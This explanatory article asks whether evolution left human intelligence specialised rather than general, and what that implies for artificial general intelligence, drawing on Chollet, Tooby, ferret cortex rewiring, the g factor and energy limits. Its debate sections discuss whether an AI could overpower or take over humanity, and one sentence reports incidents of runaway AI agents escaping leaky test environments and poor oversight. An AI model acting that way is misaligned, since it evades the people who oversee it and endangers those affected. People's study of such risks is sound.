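# Is human intelligence bounded by evolution? Specialised tools, the idea of a universal brain, and limits on artificial general intelligence

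## What is the argument that human intelligence is not general?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of fields, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists and computer scientists usually take the human mind as the standard example. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across the range of human mental tasks. Some scientists and essayists object that the human mind is a bad example of general intelligence. They argue that evolution shaped the brain for a limited set of problems, and that people get past that set mainly by making specialised tools. They also argue that the trade-offs that keep any one tool from being best at everything apply to minds, both biological and artificial. Conclusions about AI range from objections to terminology to the claim that machines will never overpower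 humanity.

General intelligence comes in degrees, and it lies between two other notions. A specialised intelligence does well on a narrow set of tasks and badly elsewhere, like a chess program that cannot play draughts. Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every computable environment, meaning every situation that some computer program could generate, and no physical system reaches it. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this ideal an exact form in 2007. They score an agent $\pi$ by

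$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where the sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$, $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the reward the agent can expect to earn in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment. Simple environments weigh more than complicated ones, but all of them count. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in an essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, remarks that Einstein would score rather low on this scale, since most possible problems are of a kind people are bad at, such as spotting the two pixels of identical colour on a television screen.

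### The steps and the three conclusions

Different authors supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs:

1. Evolution fitted the human brain to problems that mattered for survival and reproduction.
2. People go beyond those problems by making specialised tools, and written numerals or computer programs are tools in this sense as much as axes are.
3. No tool is best at everything, because a design that does better at one job does worse at another.
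4. A mind is itself a tool for solving problems.
5. So no mind, natural or artificial, is universal.

The claims about evolution and toolmaking concern only human beings. The conclusion extends to machines through two other claims, that no tool is best at everything and that a mind is a tool. A reader who rejected everything about evolution could still reach the conclusion from those two claims. The phrase "universal tool" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a tool that is best at every job or one that can do every job. Trade-offs rule out the first kind but still allow a tool that does every job tolerably, and people who call the human mind general usually mean something like that.

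Authors draw three different conclusions from these steps. The weak conclusion, which is the one in the list, is that no mind is universal. The middle conclusion is that no AI will match people across their whole range. The strong conclusion is that no AI will far exceed people at the tasks that give power over the world, such as research, persuasion and strategy. The middle and strong conclusions each need a premise that is not among the five steps. The middle one assumes that the human range is too wide for any one machine to cover, and the strong one assumes that people are already close to the best possible performance at those tasks.

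The strong conclusion does not imply the middle one either. If an AI matched people at everything but stopped at about their level, the strong conclusion would be true and the middle one false. If it were very bad at cooking and comedy but far better than any person at designing weapons, the middle conclusion would be true and the strong one false.

### Degrees of generality

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, treats generality as a matter of degree. He ranks systems by how well they handle situations that differ from those they have encountered before.

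| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its maker worked out in advance | A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind, after many examples | An image classifier that tells unseen cats from unseen dogs |
| Broad | Surprises across one wide field of activity | A robot that can walk into a strange kitchen and make coffee |
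| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People, and possibly some other animals |
| Universality | Any task that anything in our universe could practically tackle | None |

Chollet uses "generality" only for extreme generalisation within the range of human experience, which he grants is general "in a limited sense". His definition of universality is narrower than Legg and Hutter's because it excludes tasks that are computable in principle but that nobody in this universe could practically tackle. He still rejects universality as a goal for AI. In 2019 he judged that arguably no AI had yet reached even broad generalisation.

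Chollet also distinguishes what is new to a system from what is new to its maker. A program may handle a case that is new to it only because its programmer anticipated that case. For people, evolution plays the role of the programmer, yet people handle situations that none of their ancestors faced while the species was evolving. Chollet's distinction therefore supports the claim that evolution shaped the mind, but counts against the cruder claim that evolution confined the mind to the problems that shaped it.

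Chollet makes the same two points by comparing the mind with the human body. If researchers tested physical fitness with a sprint, a marathon, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, he expects that people who did well on one test would tend to do well on the others. The statistics would then yield a general factor of fitness, much like the general factor of intelligence (g) that psychologists derive from mental tests. But this would not mean that a very fit person could manage any physical task. Human bodies are useless on the surface of Venus, in the atmosphere of Jupiter and in interstellar space, and so in almost all of the universe by volume. Still, bodies that he caricatures as having evolved for running in the East African savanna can also climb Everest and swim across lakes. He thinks the mind is similar, able to handle far more than the conditions that produced it, but only a tiny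 part of the space of conceivable tasks. Pooling many people or giving them outside resources widens that range, he adds, but only by increments and never to universality.

The comparison is a good argument for the weak conclusion, but it doesn't support the other two. Machines have landed on Venus, entered Jupiter's atmosphere and left for interstellar space. Engineers designed each for its own destination, as a believer in trade-offs would expect, but the limits of the human body were no guide to what they could build. Chollet himself sees no prior reason to treat human learning efficiency as an upper bound, and he allows that people may build systems that generalise better than they do, or that have a broader scope.

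### How the argument has travelled

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, made an early version of the argument in August 2014 in a post on the forum LessWrong, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He noted that since 1956 AI researchers had repeatedly expected general intelligence and achieved narrow successes instead, in chess and in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he thought this should lower anyone's confidence that general intelligence is feasible. He called people "very far from being general intelligences" and said they would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated abstract computer picked at random. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict it. Every finite mind would therefore fail Armstrong's test, so it cannot show that the human mind is especially narrow.

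Armstrong still believed that general AI was possible and the kind most worth worrying about, but he doubted that generality is the easiest route to power. He built a toy model to show how it might not be. The model scores a mind from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the three scores to get its power. A balanced mind at (10, 10, 10) has power 1,000, while a lopsided one at (100, 5, 5) has power 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, the lopsided mind is the better choice for a builder and perhaps the greater danger. The numbers are invented and the equal effort is assumed, but the model shows that someone can accept the weak conclusion and deny the strong one without contradiction.

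A year later, John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, turned this idea into a general law. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) argues that any program that makes its owner clever about one thing also makes them stupid about others, and that there is therefore no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover.

In *The Myth of Superhuman AI*, published in April 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly slides from one conclusion to the next. He starts with the weak one, that "Humans do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs", because engineering allows only trade-offs. He predicts that no single AI will do everything people do better than they do it, which is close to the middle conclusion. Then he asks what evidence there is that people are not already at the limit of intelligence ("Why can't we be at the maximum?"), and he judges a superhuman AI highly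 unlikely, though he says he could be wrong. Trade-offs don't support the step to a human maximum, and his own examples count against it. He writes that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns and that a calculator outdoes anyone at arithmetic, and he expects AIs to exceed human thinking in many dimensions. He would answer that "smarter than humans" is meaningless where there is no single scale. He may be right, but a machine could be dangerous without ranking on any scale.

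Hoel's essay followed in July 2017, and it shifts its definition of superintelligence partway through. Hoel first describes an entity beside which people would seem like children, or at the extreme like ants. He then argues against it by analogy with a "superorganism" fitter in every environment than the best species living there: hardier than a tardigrade, quicker to double than bacteria, a better hunter than a pack of orcas. No such creature could exist, and in the same way, he says, no single network will play perfect Go, factor enormous numbers, tell a funny story and plan world domination. This is persuasive against a mind that performs every function perfectly, but an entity could make people seem like children without being perfect at anything. A reader makes a similar point in a comment under the essay, noting that the speed of light limits every machine, yet machines can still be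 very fast by human standards. Hoel has since updated the piece to drop the middle conclusion, and now expects to see "human-equivalent" general AI in his lifetime. He keeps the strong conclusion and still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

Another forum post, *Limits to Learning*, argues more from tools and culture than from trade-offs. It claims that people copy nearly everything clever they do from others, and that even counting to a hundred is a technique no one would invent alone in a lifetime. It concludes that people are not generally intelligent and that no AI will be, because neither can stray far from what it has had the chance to learn from. It accepts that a machine could be more intelligent than a person, but disputes the idea that one could take over the world at the first attempt, without the practice and conspicuous failures that every other new undertaking has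 needed.

That target is why the argument comes up so often in debates about AI catastrophe. The feared scenarios generally involve an AI that outdoes people at many things at once, so if no mind can be good at everything, they can seem ruled out before anyone discusses safety. Kelly opens by asking whether AIs will drive humanity extinct, and Hoel calls that risk radically overblown.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the argument's most prominent defender today, and he uses it more narrowly. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports a lecture in which he said that "Human intelligence is not generalized at all" and that machines could reach the human level. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he dismisses the fear of extinction,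 but he attributed the recent incidents with runaway AI agents to leaky test environments and poor oversight, which is a separate matter from specialisation.

### Chess, walking and blind spots

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author make the fullest recent case that human intelligence is not general. They argue that talk of human generality mixes up two ideas. One is breadth, meaning that an ordinary educated adult can plan, walk, handle small objects, think abstractly and make sense of a scene. The other is adaptability, meaning that people can train for almost any pursuit, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both ideas circular because each defines generality by what people do and then treats people as the model of it.

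Proponents of this argument cite Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, as evidence against breadth. Walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is hard for people and much easier for computers. Proponents argue that the skills people find simplest are the ones human survival depended on, even if those skills require demanding computation. Human breadth also has limits, since an educated adult usually cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The paradox is good evidence that human abilities are uneven and that people's sense of what is difficult is specific to humans. It is weaker evidence that those abilities are narrow, because abilities can be uneven and still cover a broad range.

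Goldfeder and colleagues answer the argument from adaptability with the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen represents the limit of human adaptation to chess so far, but they argue that he is not good at it compared with the best programs, and that a program that plays far better than he does is no longer particularly hard to write. He is good at chess for a human, and people overlook that qualification because they compare him only with other humans. As an example of a skill entirely outside the human range, they cite animals that navigate by echolocation.

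The Carlsen example shows that the best human chess is well below the best possible chess, but the dispute is about how wide a range of things people can do. On that question, chess seems to support the view that human intelligence is general. Nobody is born with a predisposition for chess in particular, as Chollet observes, so a person who plays well must have learned to do so using abilities that are useful for many other things. He adds that the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the engineers who wrote it, and they had the same kind of brain as Carlsen. The example also weakens the strong conclusion. If the best human performance at a game that people have studied for centuries is poor by machine standards, it would be odd to assume that the best human performance at strategy or persuasion is near the limit.

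In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither. Because its memory, time and attention are finite, a human brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, or rules for turning inputs into outputs. They argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are missing.

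The argument is right that a mind cannot directly see the problems it cannot conceive. But people have found many of their own gaps with instruments and mathematics. They know that bats hear sounds they cannot, and that computers do calculations they cannot. The infinitesimal fraction also proves less than it seems to, because it is infinitesimal for a mouse, a person and any computer that anyone could build. It therefore cannot show whether people are more general than mice, which they are in the ordinary sense of the word.

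Part of the disagreement is about words. Chollet accepts much the same facts about people as Goldfeder and colleagues do, but he calls human intelligence general in a limited sense, and they call that phrase a contradiction in terms. Goldfeder and colleagues also set no upper limit on machine ability. They propose aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot do at all, which amounts to denying both the middle and the strong conclusion.

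The substantive part of the argument is their claim that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Chollet holds that human skill extends far beyond the tasks that guided evolution, and gives piano-playing and linear algebra as examples. If these fall within the evolved range only because people can learn them, the claim means only that people can learn what they can learn. For it to mean more, its defenders need to describe what evolution built into the brain without relying on what people have since managed to do with it.

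## Is the human brain a set of specialised mechanisms or a general learner?

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby start from the problems that hunter-gatherers faced in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 12,000 years ago, rather than from what people do today. They infer which mechanisms natural selection would have produced in the brain to solve those problems. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) summarises the resulting view, called *massive modularity*, which holds that the mind consists of hundreds or thousands of modules, each specialised for one task that mattered to ancestral humans, such as speaking, finding the way or working out what other people believe. Opponents think the brain is mainly a learning device that acquires most of its specialised skills during life.

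### The case for many modules

In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's strict sense, a module deals with one kind of input, works fast and automatically, and has no access to what the rest of the mind knows. Optical illusions are the standard example, as Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik note in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). Two equal lines can still look unequal to somebody who has just measured them. Some animal behaviour is just as rigid. If something interrupts a digging wasp while it measures a hole for its larva, the wasp has to start the whole sequence again.

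Cosmides and Tooby argue that a mind without built-in knowledge would have too many possibilities to consider. An animal with ten possible actions at each of ten moments has ten billion sequences to choose from, and nearly all of them are useless. It has no time to try them all, and a single mistake, such as approaching a venomous snake, may kill it. A specialised module avoids the search because it already contains the relevant facts and responses. Cosmides and Tooby call general mechanisms "jacks of all trades" whose generality results in "broad ineptitude".

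Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, reduce this argument to two requirements. Whatever design our ancestors' minds had, it must have solved every problem that their survival and reproduction depended on, and it must have done so better than any competing design. But they also distinguish mechanisms from information, which evolutionary psychologists tend to conflate. A memory that can store anything is a general mechanism, even if it starts out with facts about particular dangers. The number of possibilities rules out a mind that starts out knowing nothing, but not a general mechanism supplied with specific knowledge. Wheeler and Atkinson thought such a mechanism might solve all the problems but would lose to specialised rivals. Their evidence was AI research from before deep learning, so it is too old to settle the question now.

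Tooby's iron law is that cleverness about one thing brings stupidity about others. His reason is that the world has far more structure than any brain could hold, so evolution had to find programs that were small enough to fit in a head but still yielded many useful inferences. He compares them to compression algorithms, which work by discarding nearly everything. Each program is therefore an "idiot savant" that performs brilliantly in its own field but very badly outside it.

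This explains why a program for reading facial expressions wouldn't help people avoid disease, but not why it would make them worse at it. It would make them worse only if it took up room that another program needed, or if the brain used it for the wrong problem.

Tooby thinks a mind consists of many programs. Bundling many idiot savants together expands the range of things a brain handles well and shrinks the range it handles badly, though that second range never disappears. Bundling also creates problems. The brain has to work out which program to use when, translate between programs that store information in different forms, and settle conflicts between them. For example, when Tooby was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, his terror of falling conflicted with his need to get to safety. But he treats these problems as matters of engineering, and he sets no limit on how many programs a mind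 could combine. He expects people to build new idiot savants that detect relationships no human has perceived. His law supports the weak conclusion, but it doesn't limit what a machine could do.

### How general mechanisms could evolve

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that people could not have evolved solely as general problem-solvers. They think motives supply the guidance that a general problem-solver would lack. A hungry child doesn't have to choose among infinitely many behaviours, because the child has a problem to solve and can tell from a full stomach that it is solved. The child can cry for a parent, copy someone who is eating, repeat what worked yesterday or make a plan. Evolution can therefore fix the goals and leave the means open, and a mechanism that finds better means will help its owner survive,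 however general it is.

Burkart and colleagues describe other kinds of guidance that narrow what an animal learns about without fixing its behaviour. For example, human infants prefer to look at faces, and young animals of many species attend to whatever their mother is handling.

Chiappe and MacDonald also argue that instability was itself a lasting feature of human evolution. They are responding to Cosmides and Tooby, who hold that only conditions that recur over many generations can produce complex adaptations. That seems to rule out any adaptation to novelty, since a novel problem hasn't recurred. European pollen records show repeated switches between dense, moist forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. Our ancestors therefore always needed to cope with change, even though no particular change was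 predictable. Selection could have favoured general mechanisms for this reason, but the climate record can't show that it did, because a broader diet or a thicker coat would also have helped.

Animal behaviour provides more direct evidence. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens pulled up the string with the beak, held it down with a foot, and repeated this until they reached the meat. Each movement may have been innate, but the sequence was new, and it appeared suddenly, without long trial and error. Field observers have also seen house sparrows open the doors of a bus station by triggering the automatic sensor, and crows use cars to crack palm nuts. Reports of new ways of feeding are more common for groups of birds with relatively large forebrains.

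### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

If evolution built each part of the cortex for a particular job, a part built for hearing should be bad at processing visual signals. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested something close to this in ferrets. In the experiment reported in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000), surgery at birth cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. Its connections to the auditory cortex were left intact, so that cortex developed while receiving signals from the eyes.

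In ordinary visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular angle. Cells with the same preference sit together in patches, and the patches form an orderly map. The researchers showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones, and compared the rewired auditory cortex with normal visual cortex. Individual cells were about equally selective in both. The map in the rewired cortex was cruder, with larger, less regular patches and fewer pinwheels, the points where patches for different angles meet (1.1 per square millimetre, against 4.5). The wiring between distant cells had come to partly resemble that of visual cortex.

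A follow-up experiment, described in Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), tested whether rewired ferrets saw light or in some sense heard it. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go left for a light presented to the normal side and right for a sound, then presented a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced this light as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left.

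The researchers then damaged parts of the ferrets' brains, as *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes. Damage to the usual visual pathway made no significant difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex abolished the response to light but not to sound, so the ferrets had been using auditory cortex to see.

Jacob Cannell's LessWrong essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* takes the ferrets as evidence that the cortex is general-purpose learning tissue. His universal learning machine has three parts: initial assumptions about which programs are likely to be useful, a system of rewards, and an algorithm that keeps revising the machine's own program to earn more reward. Everything is learned apart from a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. He also argues that the genome has little room for detailed brain circuits because it has to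 specify the whole body. The human primary visual cortex alone has about 200 million neurons, and repeating a simple pattern would specify them with little genetic information.

Cannell uses "universal" to mean that the machine could learn anything computable with enough resources, not that it would be good at everything in practice. His view is therefore compatible with the weak conclusion. It is also hard to refute. He says that finding things brains cannot learn would not count against it, because brains might only lack the capacity.

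Makin and Krakauer interpret the same experiments in almost the opposite way. They say that a brain area has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a new computation on it, and affects behaviour by doing so. The ferrets responded to light, but nobody showed that they used the new sensitivity to angles. Perhaps auditory cortex detects signals of any kind and was given different ones. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex cannot take on arbitrary functions at any age, even in early infancy.

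They may be underrating what the ferrets did, since the animals could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with ordinary vision. But *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* supports their caution, because it reports that some neurons in ferrets' auditory cortex respond to visual stimuli. Sharma and colleagues saw no visual activity when they imaged the primary auditory cortex of two normal ferrets, but their method pools the activity of many cells and could have missed a few scattered responsive cells.

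If Makin and Krakauer are right, the cortex isn't a blank sheet, but this gives little support to massive modularity. They explain the ferret results by supposing that the areas for sight and hearing perform much the same operation, which would be a modestly general mechanism. The experiments also concern only the first stages of sensory processing, so they don't test the more controversial modules that evolutionary psychologists propose, such as one for detecting cheats.

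Cannell also cites brain scans of blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes. These people process the echoes largely in brain areas that normally serve vision. Makin and Krakauer's theory would attribute this to capacities that the tissue had all along. Whichever explanation is right, some people can echolocate, which counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' use of echolocation as an example of a skill entirely outside the human range.

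### What the general factor shows

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists take this as evidence of general intelligence. They summarise the pattern with the general factor, *g*. In the simplest version, person $i$ gets the following score on test $j$:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + s_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the person's level on the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and $s_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to that person on that test. If $x$ and $g$ are both scaled to have a variance of 1, the factor accounts for a share $\lambda_j^2$ of the variation in scores on test $j$, and tests $j$ and $k$ correlate at $\lambda_j \lambda_k$. Burkart and colleagues put the typical share at about 40 per cent, and two tests that each had that share would correlate at 0.4. The other 60 per cent comes from narrower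 groups of skills and from single tests. Even so, *g* predicts school achievement and job performance better than specific abilities do on their own.

The equation doesn't specify what $g_i$ is. It could be the power of one mechanism that every test uses. Working memory is a good candidate, since it correlates with *g* at 0.72 on average. It could be something that affects many separate modules, such as the general health of the brain. Burkart and colleagues describe a third possibility, a model by van der Maas in which mental processes start out independent and strengthen one another as a child grows, which would produce a general factor without any general mechanism.

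Conversely, a population of equally able general learners would have no general factor, because the factor measures differences between individuals. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the related point that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one member is. The factor helps predict how well people will perform, but it provides little evidence about how many modules they have.

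A general factor in animals would at least show that the pattern doesn't depend on language or schooling. Burkart and colleagues collected the studies that had looked for one, including these:

| Animals tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 241 mice | General factor, 38% of variation |
| 30 rhesus macaques | General factor, 48% |
| 106 chimpanzees | Two separate factors |
| 99 chimpanzees | General factor |
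| 68 border collies | General factor, 17% |
| 21 bowerbirds | Weak evidence, 27.5% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | General factor, 34% |

The two chimpanzee studies used overlapping tasks but got different results. The one that found two factors also tested 105 two-year-old children and found three. Since older people reliably show a general factor, that result may reflect the tasks or the children's age more than the minds of apes. The evidence from mice is stronger. Their scores on the general factor predicted their performance on separate reasoning tests, such as inferring the meaning of a new item by elimination, and training their working memory raised their general factor scores.

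Several replies appeared alongside the review. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and deny that it justifies conclusions about how minds work or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) argue, in the words of their title, that "an all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence".

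A later study of wild birds, *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, notes that if several tasks all depend on learning by association, performance on them will correlate whether or not the animal has any broader ability. So the critics are right that correlations alone prove very little. The reasoning tests in mice go somewhat beyond correlations among simple learning tasks, but few other species have been given similar tests.

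### A large toolbox

The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, suggests how a brain could be both modular and general, starting from the metabolism of single-celled organisms. A cell that can live in many environments makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one place. Producing the surplus takes a lot of resources, but it gives evolution many ways to convert the available materials into the ones the cell needs, which makes it easier for small random changes to reach a new solution. Skeletons, by contrast, adapt slowly because no animal carries spare bones in case they turn out to be useful.

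Hanson thinks the human brain may be more like a metabolism than a skeleton. It would have an extra-large set of mental tools, each perhaps highly specialised, that it can connect in many ways, and some simple methods for searching through the combinations. A brain with a hundred tools could form a million different three-step sequences if it could use a tool more than once. The search would happen partly through evolution, partly through individual learning and partly through culture, as people copy one another's methods.

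Hanson points out that practising a task shrinks the volume of brain it activates, and that people can often recover abilities after losing brain tissue. One would expect both if the brain had spare tools and many routes to the same result. But a general learner with spare capacity would behave in much the same way, so these facts don't favour the toolbox view. Hanson also assumes that the tools connect easily, whereas Tooby thinks translating between them was one of the hard problems evolution had to solve. Hanson concludes that if no grand theory of intelligence exists, AI will improve fairly steadily as engineers collect more tools, with occasional jumps when they find an unusually powerful one.

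If the mind is made of strict modules, each handling only its own kind of problem and sharing nothing with the others, we can list what the mind can do by listing its modules. We can infer much less about human limits from a list of Hanson's tools, because those tools combine.

### Reading, algebra and chess

Writing is only a few thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection can't have produced a mechanism for reading, just as it can't have produced one for algebra or chess. Yet with enough practice, people can do all three quickly and with little effort.

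Burkart and colleagues explain this by distinguishing primary from secondary modules. A primary module is an evolved adaptation that develops in much the same way in every member of a species. A secondary module is a skill, such as solving algebraic equations, that an individual learns through effort and practice until it becomes automatic. Because the two look alike from the outside, speed and ease are poor evidence that a mechanism evolved, and some of the modules that psychologists have proposed may turn out to be learned. Even face perception, a favourite example of an evolved module, depends partly on experience. Variation between groups is a better sign of learning. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't.

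These cases show that a mechanism that evolved for survival problems is not necessarily useful only for those problems. Wheeler and Atkinson mention New Zealand's number 8 wire, which manufacturers designed for fences but which, according to local folklore, can mend almost anything. A coffee machine lacks this versatility, as does the spatial memory of birds that store food, which typically doesn't help them with other problems. Whether an evolved mechanism is confined to its original job depends on how it works, so we can't settle the question from its evolutionary history alone.

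A defender of massive modularity can reply that reading uses older mechanisms for vision and speech, and that people invented scripts and notations to suit the brains they had. This is plausible, and it means that literacy isn't evidence that human learning has no limits. But it also means that mechanisms that evolved for one purpose can combine to serve another, and the objection to the step requires only that.

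The evidence now favours a mixture, in which evolution supplied motives, biases of attention and some specialised mechanisms, and more general learning built a great deal on them. *The Evolution of Intelligence* reports that the mind is moderately modular, and that neuroscience has not found vast numbers of hardwired, sealed-off modules. Many defenders of massive modularity have loosened the definition in response. Burkart and colleagues note that some now count specialised learning systems as modules and allow for central control. These changes make the theory compatible with general intelligence, but the modules no longer offer the quick, ready-made answers it originally promised.

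Researchers still don't know how much the human brain relies on specialised mechanisms and how much on general learning. For many of the specialised mechanisms that psychologists have proposed in people, they know too little about childhood development to say how much of the content is inborn. Wheeler and Atkinson suspect that in many cases there is no firm line between specialised and general mechanisms, because one that evolved under several related pressures at once could count as either.

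## Which limits on human thinking did evolution leave?

Even a brain that learns very generally has a limited number of cells, which need food and take time to pass signals. People can also hold very little in mind at once, and they act slowly compared with how fast their senses take in information. Some of these limits may follow from what living cells can do. Others may come from conditions that no longer hold, such as scarce food, or from the way evolution builds new organs out of old ones. We can infer little about how intelligent a mind could be from a limit set by the Pleistocene diet.

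### Energy

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest, compared with about 9 per cent in other primates. According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, the human share is high because people have a great many neurons, each of which uses about the same amount of energy.

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how large a brain a primate could support on raw food. They put the cost at 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, which comes to about 516 for the 86 billion in a human brain. From the feeding times and body masses of 11 primate species, they estimated how much energy an animal gathers in an hour. A primate that weighs $M$ kilograms, has $N$ billion neurons and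 feeds for $H$ hours a day breaks even when

$$25.35\, H\, M^{0.526} = 70\, M^{0.75} + 6N$$

The left side is the energy the animal gets from food, and the right side is the energy its body and brain use. As body size increases, the body's needs grow faster than the amount of food gathered per hour, so beyond a certain size a larger body leaves less energy for the brain. By this formula, a 65-kilogram person needs about 2,120 kilocalories a day and would gather about 228 an hour, so they would have to spend 9.3 hours a day eating raw food. Gorillas average almost 8 hours of feeding a day and occasionally approach 10. A gorilla would need another 122 billion neurons and more than two extra hours of feeding a day for its brain to reach 2 per cent of its body mass, as ours does.

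Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that our ancestors probably escaped this limit by cooking, beginning with *Homo erectus*. Critics doubt the role of cooking. The intake formula comes from primates that live mostly on plants, so it leaves out the meat and fat that early humans may have eaten. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* drops the assumption that larger animals gather more food per hour, and reaches the conclusion in its title. National Geographic adds that gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which by itself might explain their long feeding hours. Both sides are arguing about how our ancestors got richer food, so if either is right, the earlier limit came from the diet and moved when the diet improved.

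Energy is a much weaker constraint for anyone with enough to eat. Ten per cent more neurons would use about 52 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in half a banana. It is less clear whether they would make a person more intelligent, because relative brain size may be only loosely related to particular abilities (*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*).

### Birth

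A human baby is born with a brain less than 30 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent for a chimpanzee. Anthropologists traditionally explain this by the *obstetrical dilemma*. On this account, walking upright favoured a narrow pelvis but large brains needed a wide one, so humans evolved to be born early and helpless.

Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, found several problems with this account. Human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's mass, so it doesn't look cut short. To give birth to a baby with a brain at the chimpanzee's stage of growth, a mother would need a pelvis less than 3 centimetres wider, which is within the range of modern women. A wider pelvis also didn't seem to make walking harder. In a study of 15 men and women, the distance between the hip joints didn't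 predict the load on the muscles that steady the pelvis.

Dunsworth and colleagues propose that the mother's energy supply sets the length of pregnancy instead, and that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than she can provide. By the sixth month she uses about twice her usual energy, as Fox News' *Why pregnancy really lasts 9 months* reports, and most people can sustain no more than 2 to 2.5 times their usual rate.

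The pelvis explanation still has defenders. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* accepts that pregnancy is not cut short, but presumes that the birth canal was one of several influences on its length. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* used the fossil pelves of australopithecines, small-brained relatives of ours that walked upright. It found that even australopithecine mothers could not, on average, have delivered babies whose brains were as close to adult size as a newborn ape's. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* raises a difficulty for the energy explanation. Mothers reach their highest sustained energy use when breastfeeding, so pregnancy may not require the most energy they can sustain. A recent review, *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy*, names both metabolism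 and the pelvis as constraints, and the evidence doesn't justify ruling out either.

Both explanations concern the size of the brain at birth, and most of its growth comes later, so the dispute matters less for adult intelligence. A mother's energy could still limit the adult brain indirectly, by limiting what she can give a child early in life. A caesarean section can now bypass the birth canal, and other people can help to feed the child, but neither changes how much energy a pregnant woman's body can supply.

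### Wiring and noise

Nerve signals are slow, travelling at about one metre a second in the thinnest fibres and about 100 in thick, insulated ones. At one metre a second, a signal takes 150 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Thicker fibres would be faster, but they take up more room, which pushes cells further apart and lengthens the wiring. A larger brain therefore can't connect every cell to every other. It has to keep most connections short, so distant parts share less information.

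Making everything smaller would shorten the wiring but add noise. A neuron signals by opening tiny channels in its membrane, and each channel opens and closes partly at random. In a thick fibre, this randomness averages out across thousands of channels, but in a very thin fibre, a few chance openings can distort a signal or set off a false one.

Noise limits how small neurons can be, but it probably isn't what makes people slow. Zheng and Meister note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that a single fibre in the optic nerve can time a signal's arrival to within a millisecond. A single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey does. Most neurons in the brain also work below their top speed. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* reports that evolution usually favoured more information per unit of energy over more information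 per second. So part of the cells' apparent limit is another result of food being hard to get.

### A few items at a time

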